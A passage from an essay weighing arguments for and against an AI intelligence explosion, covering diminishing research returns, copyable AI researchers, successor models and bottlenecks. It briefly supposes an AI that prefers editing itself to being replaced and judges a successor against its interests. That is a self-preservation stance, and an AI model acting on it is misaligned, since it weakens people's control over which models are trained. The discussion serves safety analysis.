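His argument from performance is weaker. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and it would be odd to say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather forecasting, exponentially more computing has brought only linear gains. But Ord noted that chess ratings are logarithmic. Chalmers had warned that if his own argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for some rescaled version of that measure. We need to know how much a gain on any of these scales helps with building the next system, and chess ratings don't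 measure that.

In *Rebooting the singularity*, the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson reply to Thorstad and other sceptics by defending both a weak and a strong version of the singularity hypothesis. They argue that the weak version is much easier to support and nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* gives up the most extreme scenarios but finds it credible that AI could change enough in a short time to matter for safety.

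Thorstad writes that falling research productivity may not severely threaten research that goes only slightly beyond what we know. His arguments therefore don't rule out a few years of very fast progress.

The best reply to Thorstad's argument that good ideas get harder to find is that the number of researchers can grow. He acknowledges that the standard growth models already include diminishing returns, and they can still produce explosive growth. Drug companies in the 1950s couldn't copy their best chemists, but AI researchers could be copied. To rule out acceleration, Thorstad would need to show that the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than a workforce that can be copied, and his examples don't show that.

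How much the copies would add is also in dispute. When Kirk-Giannini presented the paper on the EA Forum, a reader objected to the assumption that research effort rises in proportion to the number of AI researchers. Kirk-Giannini replied that a company that keeps hiring has to settle for weaker and weaker candidates, while every copy of a talented researcher, Ava, would be as good as the first. The reader accepted that a couple of Avas would do roughly proportionate work, but thought that a company full of them would share all her blind spots. Kirk-Giannini could be right about a few copies and the reader about many, and an explosion would need a very large number.

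### Is building a successor self-improvement?

Training a successor from scratch leaves the old model unchanged, so the old model hasn't improved itself in the ordinary sense. But Chalmers's argument describes a series of systems in which each creates the next, and Shanahan, in *Satori Before Singularity*, also states the hypothesis in terms of an AI that designs a successor. Neither version requires the creator and its successor to be the same individual.

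The loop does require the successor to take over the research. Suppose an AI helps to build a better successor, but the company sells it as a poetry writer and keeps the old model doing the research. The next round of research will be no better. If the successor replaces the old model as the researcher, the loop closes even if the two share no weights or code. An AI that rewrites its own code just to write better poems has improved itself, but without any recursion.

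The difference between self and successor still matters in two ways. First, an agent that rewrites its scaffolding keeps everything it has learned, while a successor with a new design has to learn again, so each generation takes much longer. Second, an AI might be more willing to edit itself than to be replaced. Chalmers thinks a lack of motivation is the most likely thing to prevent an explosion, and one of his examples is an AI smart enough to see that creating a successor isn't in its interests. But an AI's preferences needn't stop the process as long as people decide which models to train.

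### A claim about bottlenecks

None of the four rules draws a line that both fits our idea of a mind and predicts growth. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't require one, because it rests only on the claim that every earlier loop ran through human brains, a step that hardly improved, and that an AI doing the research could improve that step too. Clark and Chalmers could accept this claim, and so could Adams and Aizawa, because it doesn't depend on where the mind ends.

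Stated this way, the claim gives minds no special status, since a factory that always takes three months to make a chip is the same kind of obstacle. The claim could also be false. If Chollet is right that brains were never much of a limit on AI design, better thinking will make little difference. A laboratory could test this by speeding up only the thinking and measuring how much sooner each improvement arrives.

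Amdahl's law applies even where thinking is the main limit. In the second laboratory above, infinitely fast thinking would only cut the time for each improvement from 100 hours to 30.
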